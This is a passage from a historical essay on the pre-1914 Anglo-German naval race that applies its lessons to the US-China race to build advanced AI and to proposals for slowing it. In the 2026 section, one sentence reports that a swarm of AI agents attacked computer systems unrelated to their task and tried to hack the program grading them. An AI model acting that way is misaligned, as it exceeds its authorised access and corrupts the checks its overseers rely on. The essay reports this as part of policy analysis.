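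He said a 60 per cent margin in dreadnoughts was enough only because Britain had a much larger lead in pre-dreadnoughts. As those older ships lost their value, the margin in new ships would have to rise. Every extra German dreadnought would devalue the older ships sooner, so he would answer each one with two British dreadnoughts.

Churchill also thought it wasteful to order a ship before the navy needed it. A battleship began to go out of date as soon as the Admiralty settled its design, and nearly three years of its life had passed by the time it entered service. His view was much closer to the Admiralty's old policy of waiting than to Fisher's policy in 1905.

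Under its existing navy law, Germany would begin 12 capital ships in six years, while Britain would begin 21. The 1912 amendment to the law, or Novelle, added two German ships with fixed starting dates, so Churchill added four British ones, bringing the totals to 14 and 25. Germany would pay for two more battleships, but its new ships would fall from 57 to 56 per cent of the British number.

Churchill meant the rule to discourage the Germans. In August 1912 he wrote to the editor J. L. Garvin that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war" (quoted in Maurer, 2014). There is some evidence that it worked. Captain Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported several times after 1912 that Tirpitz and the supporters of a big navy were losing influence. He thought so because he believed British resolve had discredited them, according to *Britannia Victorious?*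 (Seligmann, 2024). But they had not given up: in June 1912, within weeks of the Novelle's passage, the German Navy League called for five more armoured cruisers and some 5,000 more men by 1917, and officials from Tirpitz's own office attended the meeting. No further Novelle followed before the war.

### The naval holiday

In the same speech Churchill suggested that neither country begin any capital ships in 1913. He repeated the idea twice, and it became known as the naval holiday.

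| Offer | Year without new ships | British ships dropped | German ships dropped | German response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1912 | 1913 | 5 | 3 | No official reply |
| 26 March 1913 | 1914, or 1915 if that was too soon | 4 | 2 | Bethmann asked in public for concrete proposals; Berlin asked in private for silence |
| 18 October 1913 | 1914 | 4 | 2 | Tirpitz rejected it in February 1914 |

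Churchill told the Commons in 1912 that if Germany began no ships, Britain would begin none either, without a signed agreement. He said that by not building three ships, Germany would save more than £6 million and prevent Britain from building five, more than he expected Germany to destroy in a successful battle.

Churchill made the economic argument for a pause a year later. In Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he said that a 30-knot ship has no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship has over a 17-knot one, though the faster pair might cost twice as much. He compared the great powers to half a dozen manufacturers who scrapped their machinery every year without selling more goods or making more profit. A pause, he argued, would leave every navy's relative position unchanged.

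Berlin did not believe that the pause would affect both countries equally. German newspapers claimed that Churchill wanted to give British shipyards time to catch up on late work, while German yards, which were short of orders, would have to close, according to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913). Churchill had given them grounds for this suspicion in the speech containing the second offer, when he told the Commons that British yards were extremely congested and that delays to ships already ordered were adding about £1 million to the year's estimates.

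The Germans could also object that Britain's 60 per cent standard left out ships from the empire, which might end up in the North Sea. Canada was discussing three battleships, the Malay States were paying for one, and Churchill had said that these would come on top of the standard. He replied that a holiday could cover the whole empire, but that answered the objection for only a single year.

Maurer gives other reasons, which had more to do with German politics. Tirpitz feared that a year without new ships would encourage his opponents in the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had been the largest party since January 1912. In late spring 1913 he complained that the deputies were no longer so hostile to such a pause. The Kaiser took the proposal as a personal affront and sent word to Churchill that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. The German government still wanted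 a political understanding with Britain before it would limit its fleet, as it had during the Haldane mission.

In public Bethmann was friendlier. On 7 April 1913 he told the Reichstag that being able to make such a proposal at all was a great step forward, and that Germany would wait for concrete terms, according to Papers Past's *Britain and Germany*. Maurer calls this disingenuous, because Berlin had instructed its ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, to tell Grey that it wanted to hear no more about a naval holiday. But Bethmann was correct that Britain had made no formal offer. Grey confirmed in Hansard that the government had raised the matter only in public speeches. Tirpitz used the same excuse in February 1914, then added that Germany would refuse a formal proposal too.

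Many people in London were just as unenthusiastic. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought any negotiation with such an unscrupulous opponent was dangerous, and King George V wanted Churchill to drop the subject. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence, assumed that Churchill was playing to the radical Liberals. Churchill partly admitted this in May 1914, when he told Asquith and Grey that he expected no agreement but had great difficulty defending the cost of the navy. Maurer, writing for a magazine devoted to Churchill, presents the holiday as a sincere attempt to prevent a war. The letters he quotes suggest that Churchill would have welcomed a German acceptance but could also have used a refusal to defend naval spending.

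Churchill wrote that letter because he hoped to visit the naval regatta at Kiel in June 1914 and talk to Tirpitz. He wanted to discuss his proposed naval holiday, a limit on the size of capital ships, a less dangerous concentration of fleets in home waters, and mutual inspection of shipyards to reduce spying. Grey objected and suggested that the naval attachés talk first, and Asquith supported him. A British squadron went to Kiel without Churchill and was still there on 28 June when news came that a Bosnian Serb had shot the heir to the Austrian throne.

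### Tirpitz's ratio and the army's money

In February 1913 Tirpitz seemed to accept the British standard. He told the Reichstag's budget committee that he had no objection to a ratio of 10 to 16 between the battle fleets for the next few years, according to an authorised summary in The Spectator's *In the Budget Committee of the German Reichstag on Friday*.

Tirpitz and Churchill counted different ships. The New York Times' *British Navy Ratio Not Quite Germany's* (1913) explained that Tirpitz counted squadrons of eight battleships, old and new together, and found eight British squadrons to five German. Churchill's ratio covered only dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and he meant to raise it as the older ships dropped out. On Tirpitz's reading, by contrast, the existing balance would continue indefinitely.

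Churchill saw the danger of making too much of the remark. Britain did have its 60 per cent in completed ships that March, as he confirmed in Hansard (1913), so Tirpitz's own logic could be used to argue that Germany should stop building until Britain began more ships. He told the Commons that pressing this argument on Berlin would bring only a refusal and bad feeling.

Tirpitz had little choice but to sound moderate, because the army now took priority over the navy in German spending. War in the Balkans in the autumn of 1912 had nearly driven Turkey out of Europe and strengthened Serbia, Austria's enemy, while France and Russia were enlarging their armies. In 1913 the German government asked for well over 100,000 more soldiers and imposed a special levy on wealth to pay for them. Adolf Wermuth, the head of the treasury, had resigned in 1912 over the naval increases, and Maurer describes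 his successor as equally opposed to them.

As a result, the German naval budget grew much more slowly. It had risen by more than 60 per cent between 1906 and 1909, but over the three years from 1911–12 to 1914–15 it rose by only 6 per cent, from £22.0 million (Hansard 1912) to £23.4 million (Hansard 1914). Prices and the cost of each ship also rose in those years.

The race slackened because money ran short and the 1908 law had already provided for slower building from 1912. Nobody in Berlin formally decided to stop competing. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz had concluded that more ships would only help Churchill get more money, but the Kaiser still wanted them. Tirpitz was also asking for another 150 to 200 million marks to keep the fleet readier for war, and Bethmann held him off. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* argues that the outcome had been clear almost from the start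 and that German naval leaders struggled until 1914 to admit it.

### The British and French fleets

The extra crews in Germany's 1912 Novelle had a more lasting effect on British diplomacy than the extra ships did. The Admiralty wanted more battleships ready in the North Sea at all times, and the quickest way to get them was to bring them back from the Mediterranean. In 1912 it moved its Malta battleships to Gibraltar, from which they could join the home fleets within days. That September France moved its Atlantic battleships from Brest to Toulon, on its Mediterranean coast.

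Britain and France moved their ships for different reasons. Britain was short of both ships and trained crews at home, while France wanted to protect its route to its troops in North Africa. But the moves complemented each other. The French fleet could now watch the Austrian and Italian fleets in the Mediterranean, while France's Channel and Atlantic coasts were left to small craft that could not stop the German fleet.

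The French government wanted to know who would defend those coasts. On 22 and 23 November 1912, Grey and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, exchanged letters agreeing that if either country had serious reason to expect an unprovoked attack by a third power, the two governments would discuss whether to act together. They also stated that talks between their military and naval experts did not bind either government to fight, and that the position of the fleets was not based on any promise to cooperate in war.

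According to *The Millstone*, a history of the British commitment to France, London had for years avoided putting anything in writing and gave way only after constant French pressure. Each request for closer cooperation, in 1906, 1908, 1911 and 1912, came from Paris. The book argues that in an entente, as in an alliance, the stronger partner is at the mercy of the weaker. Whenever Grey tried to limit the talks, the French could reply that this made the Entente worthless.

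Historians have long argued over whether Britain had a moral duty to France. Victor Huguet, the French military attaché who helped to start the army talks in 1906, accepted that Britain had kept its freedom to decide, yet thought the talks created "an undertaking of sorts, at any rate a moral one". The historian Trevor Wilson objects that Huguet held two contradictory views and that Britain was not bound by the one that suited France. Wilson's objection is a good one for the army talks, since a plan to send troops commits nobody until the troops sail. It is weaker for the fleets, because France had actually moved its battleships away and Britain had gained from the move.

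On Saturday 1 August 1914, the cabinet seemed to have ruled out immediate intervention. On Sunday it authorised Grey to tell Cambon that the British fleet would give all the protection in its power if German ships came through the North Sea or into the Channel to attack French coasts or shipping. Grey's critics later claimed that this commitment to France, rather than any duty to Belgium, first moved the cabinet. *The Millstone* accepts that claim only with heavy qualifications where Grey himself is concerned.

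Britain's promise to protect the northern French coast from the German fleet did not make war certain. Germany offered to keep its fleet away from that coast if Britain stayed neutral, which would have satisfied the promise. Most of the ministers who still had doubts came to support war only when Germany demanded passage through Belgium.

### Ships and money in 1914

| Capital ships, 1914 | Britain | Germany | British ships for every 10 German |
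|---|---|---|---|
| In service when war broke out | 29 | 17 | 17.1 |
| In service or under construction | 45 | 26 | 17.3 |
| Six-year programmes announced from 1912 | 25 | 14 | 17.9 |

The first row repeats the count given earlier, and the second comes from *The Making of a Naval Race*. Other counts differ by a few ships, mainly over vessels finishing their trials that summer. Britain was comfortably above Churchill's 16 to 10 ratio on both measures. Its newest ships were also more powerful. Churchill said in March 1913 that Britain had sixteen ships with 13.5-inch guns built or building, and that all would be afloat before any other navy had a ship with guns of that power.

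Skold measures the British fleet as a percentage of the German one over a longer period. In 1898 Britain had 39 capital ships to Germany's eight, or 487.5 per cent. From 1906 to 1915 the average was about 166 per cent, with a high of 200 per cent in 1910 and 147.6 per cent in 1914.

Skold generally counts only ships that each navy rated first-class in a given year, so his percentages jump whenever a new type appears. His average for 1899 to 1915 is 409 per cent, which he calls misleading because the *Dreadnought* had briefly given Britain almost the only modern ship in the world. His figure for 1914 would fit 31 British and 21 German ships, so he probably includes several German ships that other counts leave out. The ship totals are a safer guide for that year, but his longer series shows how much of Britain's old superiority had gone.

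Britain did gain ground in small craft. Skold finds that the two navies had about the same number of torpedo boats, small destroyers and submarines from 1893 to 1898, but that Britain had on average twice as many as Germany from 1899 to 1915, even though it was also building dreadnoughts.

Germany spent about £72 million on new ships and their guns from 1898–99, the year of the first Navy Law, to 1910–11, while Britain spent about £138 million, according to Hansard (1911) for 22 March. The British total includes an estimate of £9 million for 1907–08. The gap was much narrower at the height of the race. In the three years from 1908–09, Britain spent £34.5 million and Germany £29.4 million, according to Hansard (1911) for 13 March.

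By 1914–15 the British naval budget was about £51.5 million, £18 million more than in 1905–06. The Spectator (1914) noted that no First Lord had ever presented larger estimates. They were more than twice the German figure, but this overstates Britain's advantage, because they included nearly £4 million for pensions, the coastguard and similar items that Germany paid for outside its naval budget, and the German navy had cheap conscripts. A wartime article in the archive of the National Library of New Zealand puts the German navy at 79,386 men in 1914, almost double the number in 1905, and the British navy at 151,000, an increase of less than a fifth.

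German shipbuilding explains only part of the late rise in British naval spending, because a navy of that size had become expensive even when Germany was slowing down. Churchill said in 1913 that less work was being done on dreadnoughts than in either of the previous two years. He attributed the increase to larger crews, higher prices, late deliveries, and new services such as oil fuel, aircraft and wireless.

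### Did each side build because the other did?

The best-known mathematical account of arms races is by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described two countries with armaments x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's armaments grow. In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to the other's arms, and a larger k means a more nervous or determined response. The term −ax is the restraining effect of cost, which grows with the forces the country already has. The term g covers motives for arming even against an unarmed neighbour, such as ambition or an old grievance, and is negative if goodwill prevails. For the second country, l, b and h have the same meanings as k, a and g.

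To see when such a race settles down, suppose that y stays fixed. The first country stops adding arms when ky − ax + g = 0, which gives x = (ky + g)/a. Each extra unit on the other side therefore makes it want k/a more units of its own. By the same reasoning, each of those units makes the second country want l/b more. One full round of replies multiplies the original increase by:

(k/a) × (l/b) = kl/ab

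If ab is greater than kl, this number is below 1, so each round is smaller than the one before and the two countries' arms settle at fixed levels. If kl is greater than ab, each round is larger than the one before, and arms grow until something outside the equations stops them.

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. Their combined spending rose from about £199 million to £289 million, and the increase grew every year, as the model predicts for an unstable race. The fit is very close, but it rests on four yearly increases, and Richardson assumed that both sides had the same coefficients. He also left Britain out, and most of the money in those budgets went to armies, so his famous example is mainly evidence about the race on land.

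The naval race can be put in the same terms because both admiralties thought in ratios. Churchill wanted 1.6 British ships for each German one, so k/a was 1.6. Tirpitz originally wanted a fleet two-thirds as large as Britain's, so l/b was about 0.67. The product is 1.07, slightly above 1, which means the two governments could never have stopped building while each insisted on its own ratio. If Germany had built ten more ships, Britain would have wanted 16 more, and Germany would then have needed nearly 11 extra ships instead of ten to restore its two-thirds. The ratio of 10 to 16 that Tirpitz accepted in 1913 makes the product exactly 1, so the two sides' demands would have matched if they had been counting the same ships.

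In practice, Germany's Navy Laws fixed its building rate years ahead, with little regard to British building. The rate fell from four ships a year to two in 1912, although Britain had just added ten ships under the 1909 programme. Tirpitz enlarged the laws when public anger over the Boer War, Algeciras and Agadir gave him the chance. In Richardson's model, this pattern mostly reflects h, Germany's wish for a great fleet whatever Britain did, while l, its response to British building, was close to zero in the short run. The main exception is the *Dreadnought*, which made Germany build bigger and more expensive ships without changing the number of battleships in the law.

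Britain reacted much more directly, but not steadily. Between 1904–05 and 1908–09 its spending on new ships and guns fell from £13.0 million to £8.5 million, while Germany's rose from £4.3 million to £7.8 million. An equation with a constant k cannot easily produce a fall like that, even allowing for the cost of earlier ships. British spending then jumped to £14.7 million in 1910–11 because ministers had changed their forecast of how fast Germany could build, and the new forecast was wrong.

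From 1912 Britain responded to German shipbuilding according to an announced rule. Churchill called the German programme one of "causation" and the British one of "consequence", which fairly described ship numbers in those years. Britain built largely in response to Germany, while Germany built largely to meet the requirements of a law that Tirpitz had written to win concessions from Britain. Bönker considers it misleading to call the race the prototype of modern arms races, and Richardson's equations suggest why. Only Britain was adjusting its numbers to the other country's from year to year, so the race could slow down without an agreement.

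### The race and the war

The crisis that led to war began in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of its archduke and declared war on 28 July 1914. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and then on France, and the German army entered Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war on Germany the same day. No government went to war over battleships, and none of the demands exchanged that July concerned fleet size.

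Anglo-German relations had also been improving. In February 1913 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, spoke of working "hand in hand" with Britain, and the two governments cooperated that winter to contain the Balkan wars. Skold thinks that if the story had ended in 1912, Britain would simply have won the race. He also sees a strong case that the war broke out for unrelated reasons after the rivalry had eased. By his summary, the historians Zara Steiner and Keith Neilson go further and argue that Britain could not have gained from staying neutral, because either Germany would have dominated the Continent or a victorious France and Russia would have had no reason to remain friendly. On this view, Britain would have faced the same choice in 1914 even without Tirpitz's battleships.

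Paul Kennedy argues that the only war the British cabinet debated joining in July 1914 was one against Germany, on the side of France and Russia. In 1900 France and Russia had been Britain's most likely enemies, and the German fleet was a large part of the reason for the change. Seligmann and two German colleagues write, more cautiously, that the race created the "environment" in which Britain entered the war. Churchill wrote afterwards that the hammers in the German dockyards had been forging the coalition that defeated Germany. He was defending his own record, but his claim was true of many Liberals, who disliked military spending and had little natural sympathy for Russia.

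In his memoirs, Tirpitz blamed British hostility and clumsy German diplomacy, and called the Moroccan crisis of 1911 the worst misfortune in Anglo-German relations. The crisis did harm relations, but the British were quick to see a threat in a German gunboat at Agadir partly because Germany had spent ten years building a fleet against them.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. The naval race explains very little about why Austria attacked Serbia or why Germany supported Austria. It explains much more about which side Britain was on, and the fleet movements of 1912 show this most clearly. Without the German fleet, the Admiralty would have had no need to strip the Mediterranean of ships, France would have had less reason to leave its northern coast open, and the cabinet would not have had to decide on 2 August whether to defend that coast.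 Samuel Williamson, whose work Skold cites, thinks this naval commitment influenced the British more than the army talks did.

Britain might have fought for Belgium, or to prevent a French defeat, even without the naval race. Tirpitz had promised in 1900 that the German fleet would make war with Germany too risky for the greatest naval power, but it did not deter Britain from declaring war on 4 August 1914.

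## The argument that rivals will build it anyway, applied to AI

The usual defence of the *Dreadnought* is that other navies would soon have built such a ship anyway. American AI companies and officials now make the same argument about advanced AI, with China as the main rival. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person.

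The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will develop the capability whatever the frontrunner does.
2. Coming second would be much worse than coming first.
3. The frontrunner's lead will last long enough to use.
4. The frontrunner will use it well, for instance to make the technology safe.

The first premise is a claim about p in the threshold calculation for the *Dreadnought*, and the second is a claim about D. The last two premises matter most to people who think staying ahead will make AI safer.

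### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected automated researchers to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical lead over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He thought a safety treaty with China was fanciful because each side would gain too much by breaking it. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it if necessary, perhaps by delaying for six months or giving much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

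Later that year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in an essay that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in AI. Mateusz, who analysed the race argument at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, thinks these two essays did the most to spread it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

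Companies and the government have repeated the argument since. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, complained that the Biden administration had not acted fast or decisively enough to extend America's lead. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. The same month President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version of the order in June.

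The fullest recent reply is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026). They think a race could go wrong in three ways: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI. They also doubt that China is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

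### AI writers on the naval race

Writers on AI seldom mention the *Dreadnought*. The clearest exception is *AI Race*, a guest article by Prasad and Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They wrote it in response to a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They call a race definite if it has a finish line and the winner stays the winner, as in a marathon. They considered the Anglo-German naval race indefinite because neither country could win it for good and each had to worry constantly about its position.

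Prasad and Welch think AI is also an indefinite race, so the United States has to stay ahead throughout. If China caught up but did not expect to stay level, its leaders might decide to attack Taiwan before the chance passed. Prasad and Welch would accept a slowdown only if worries about safety became overwhelming.

They write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts and Britain two. But at the end of that year Germany had none in service and Britain had four, counting battlecruisers. Their figures match the number of capital ships each country ordered in its 1908–09 programme. Confusing orders with finished ships makes it look as if Germany had overtaken Britain.

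The real figures give their conclusion only limited support. At the end of 1908 Britain was just one ship ahead in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, yet Germany did not see this as a chance to attack. Britain still had far more ships ready to fight, and German leaders were more afraid that Britain would attack them. The race was also less open-ended than the article suggests, since by the spring of 1914 Tirpitz saw no point in asking for more ships. An editor's note in the article adds that navies before 1914 had spent too little on submarines, so the countries were partly competing in the wrong weapon.

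Other writers mostly draw on the Cold War. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer a deal like the one it offered on nuclear technology, which gave other countries help with peaceful uses in return for a promise not to build bombs. Ferguson, the historian who blamed British inflexibility for the failure of the 1912 talks, compares AI with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He wants the two superpowers to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control.

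### Would China build it anyway?

Aschenbrenner wrote that China would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, and he expected American breakthroughs, profits and giant data centres to wake them. He did not claim that China was already racing. Predicting that China will react to American progress is different from predicting that it would build superintelligence if the United States held back. German designers changed their plans in early 1905 in reply to British ships, and Chinese planners might respond similarly to American AI.

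Public evidence about China's aims is limited. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in specific applications. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's call for a new Manhattan Project cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

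There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. NBC News reported that October that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plan supports the first premise even though it is not government policy, because the company would be a rival with or without instructions from Beijing. Officials' public statements are also a poor guide to what a secret programme might be doing.

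Even the critics partly accept that rivals will build superintelligence in the long run. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let many groups build it on ordinary hardware. The disagreement is about how much time an American slowdown would gain. It might gain years if Chinese companies depend heavily on American chips and methods, since they would slow down too, but only a few months if they can manage alone.

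### How bad it would be to come second

Aschenbrenner thought that even a few months' lead could be decisive if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves quickly. The leading country might be able to find and destroy its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers before they could fire. Rendall and colleagues take this seriously but report two objections. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such an attack, even one by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to pass on any breakthrough before it gives a lasting advantage.

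Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would let the winner dominate its rival. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not get the governments it wanted there, and China is far more powerful than any of them. If the winner's advantage fell short of complete dominance, the United States and China might end up with more dangerous weapons and a standoff like the Cold War.

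Even some people who want the United States to keep up think its leaders have not explained what coming second would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should count for more than factories, energy, alliances and skilled engineers. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, which is a fair point in general but less reassuring for Taiwan.

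Still, coming second could be much worse in AI than it would have been for Britain in 1905. British yards could have caught up before a rival with the first dreadnought had built a fleet of them, but a company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines almost immediately. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If that continues, a country that falls behind may find it very hard to recover.

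The same fear makes a race dangerous for the country in front. Rendall and colleagues think either nuclear power would normally be unwilling to attack the other over a research programme, but might take the risk if it saw that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

### How long a lead lasts

Chinese AI companies remain close to the most advanced American ones despite having much less hardware of their own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The article cites an estimate that Huawei, a Chinese maker of AI chips, would reach only 4 per cent of its American competitor Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close partly by smuggling in chips and using American computing power through data centres abroad.

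If this is right, it weakens the first premise as well as the third. Companies that keep up by using the leader's chips would probably fall behind, or at least slow down, if the supply of new chips stopped. A small lead would also be of little use for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and that a two-year lead could make all the difference.

Anthropic's answer is to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. But the American government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government is not fully committed to a race either.

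### When slowing down makes sense

The length of a frontrunner's lead also affects whether slowing down alone is in its interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this with two countries, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of reaching superintelligence first but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The best choice depends on how far ahead the Frontrunner is, how much the winner gains, how certain the countries are that they can build superintelligence, and how bad it would be to lose control of it.

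A simplified version with invented chances of winning illustrates this. Suppose the Frontrunner has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both countries race or both pause, 60 per cent if only the Frontrunner pauses, and 95 per cent if only the Laggard does. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and loss of control gives both countries a payoff of −C. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

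If the Laggard races, the Frontrunner can expect:

Racing: 0.80 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.68 − 0.15C

Pausing: 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.15C = 0.60 − 0.06C

Pausing is better when 0.09C is more than 0.08, that is, when C is above 0.89. So if losing control would be about as bad as a safe win would be good, the Frontrunner should pause, even against a racing rival.

The Laggard has more reason to take risks. If the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard can expect 0.34 − 0.06C from racing and 0.20 from pausing, so it races unless C is above 2.33. The outcomes are:

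| Cost of losing control (C) | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.89 | Races | Races |
| 0.89 to 2.33 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 2.33 | Pauses | Pauses |

The result changes a great deal if the two countries are level. Assume each has a 50 per cent chance when both do the same thing, and only 20 per cent if it pauses alone. If its rival is racing, a country can expect 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.20 − 0.12C from pausing, so it should now pause only if C is above 7.5. If its rival is pausing, it can expect 0.68 − 0.12C from racing and 0.50 from pausing, so it should pause once C is above 1.5. Between 1.5 and 7.5, each country does best by copying the other, and they will both race or both pause depending on what each expects the other to do.

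Roussel and colleagues call this last case a world of trust. If Chinese companies are close behind the American ones, this case may describe the present better than the one with a strong Frontrunner. A leader would then have little reason to slow down alone, but good reason to seek a joint slowdown that each side could check. The model leaves out competition between companies. Governments will also act on how dangerous they believe AI is, and their beliefs may be far from the truth. Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI is growing, and cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

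### What the leaders did in 2026

Staff at the leading companies asked for a slower pace before their bosses did. In the summer of 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI.

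Amodei published his proposal a few days later. Besides the faster progress, he was worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult.
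- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now considered current models excellent subjects for study. He did not want to stop training, and he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. This is much less than using a lead to slow down, since the slower pace depended on other companies and governments.

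Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of three rivals, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, backed the proposal within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, had already opposed slowing down. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

The critics disagreed with one another as well as with Amodei. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought he would give away the American lead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection is a good reason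 not to let Anthropic write the rules, but not a reason to reject a slowdown that someone else supervises.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, writing that the accord encouraged other companies to accept outside evaluators.

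The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Like the exchange of shipbuilding information that Britain and Germany discussed before the Agadir crisis, a hotline doesn't limit what either side can build, so it is easier to accept.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still rejected a full pause, because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

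An American law of this kind would not bind Chinese companies, which could use the time to catch up. The plan therefore depends on China slowing down or on better export controls. Amodei wants both, which would mean asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while denying it the chips it seeks. In 1912 Germany asked for British neutrality in return for naval limits, and China may well ask for something in return for limits on AI.

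Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If that is true, it is the best evidence for the fourth premise, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company. The other public evidence suggests that leaders will accept inspection on their own but will slow down only if their competitors do.

### What a national project would do with its lead

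Putting the leading American companies into one national project would remove part of this problem. Ferguson describes two AI races, one between the United States and China and the other among about five companies, or perhaps only two. A single project would end the race among the American companies, and its managers could delay a model without losing customers. The American government can already restrain a leading company. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

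But officials would still be competing with China. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration talks about global dominance and has shown little interest in alignment. The federal AI standards centre has a budget of only $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a top company pays a senior researcher. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. They quote a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

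Britain's example is discouraging. It used its early lead in dreadnoughts mainly to save money, then ordered many more ships in 1909 because mistaken forecasts had caused alarm. A secret AI project would have to guess at the progress of another secret project with much less evidence than the Admiralty had. Secrecy would also make it harder to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei wants. A national project would probably use its lead to stay ahead, unless a law specified in advance which warning signs would force it to stop and who would judge them.

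### Where the comparison with battleships fails

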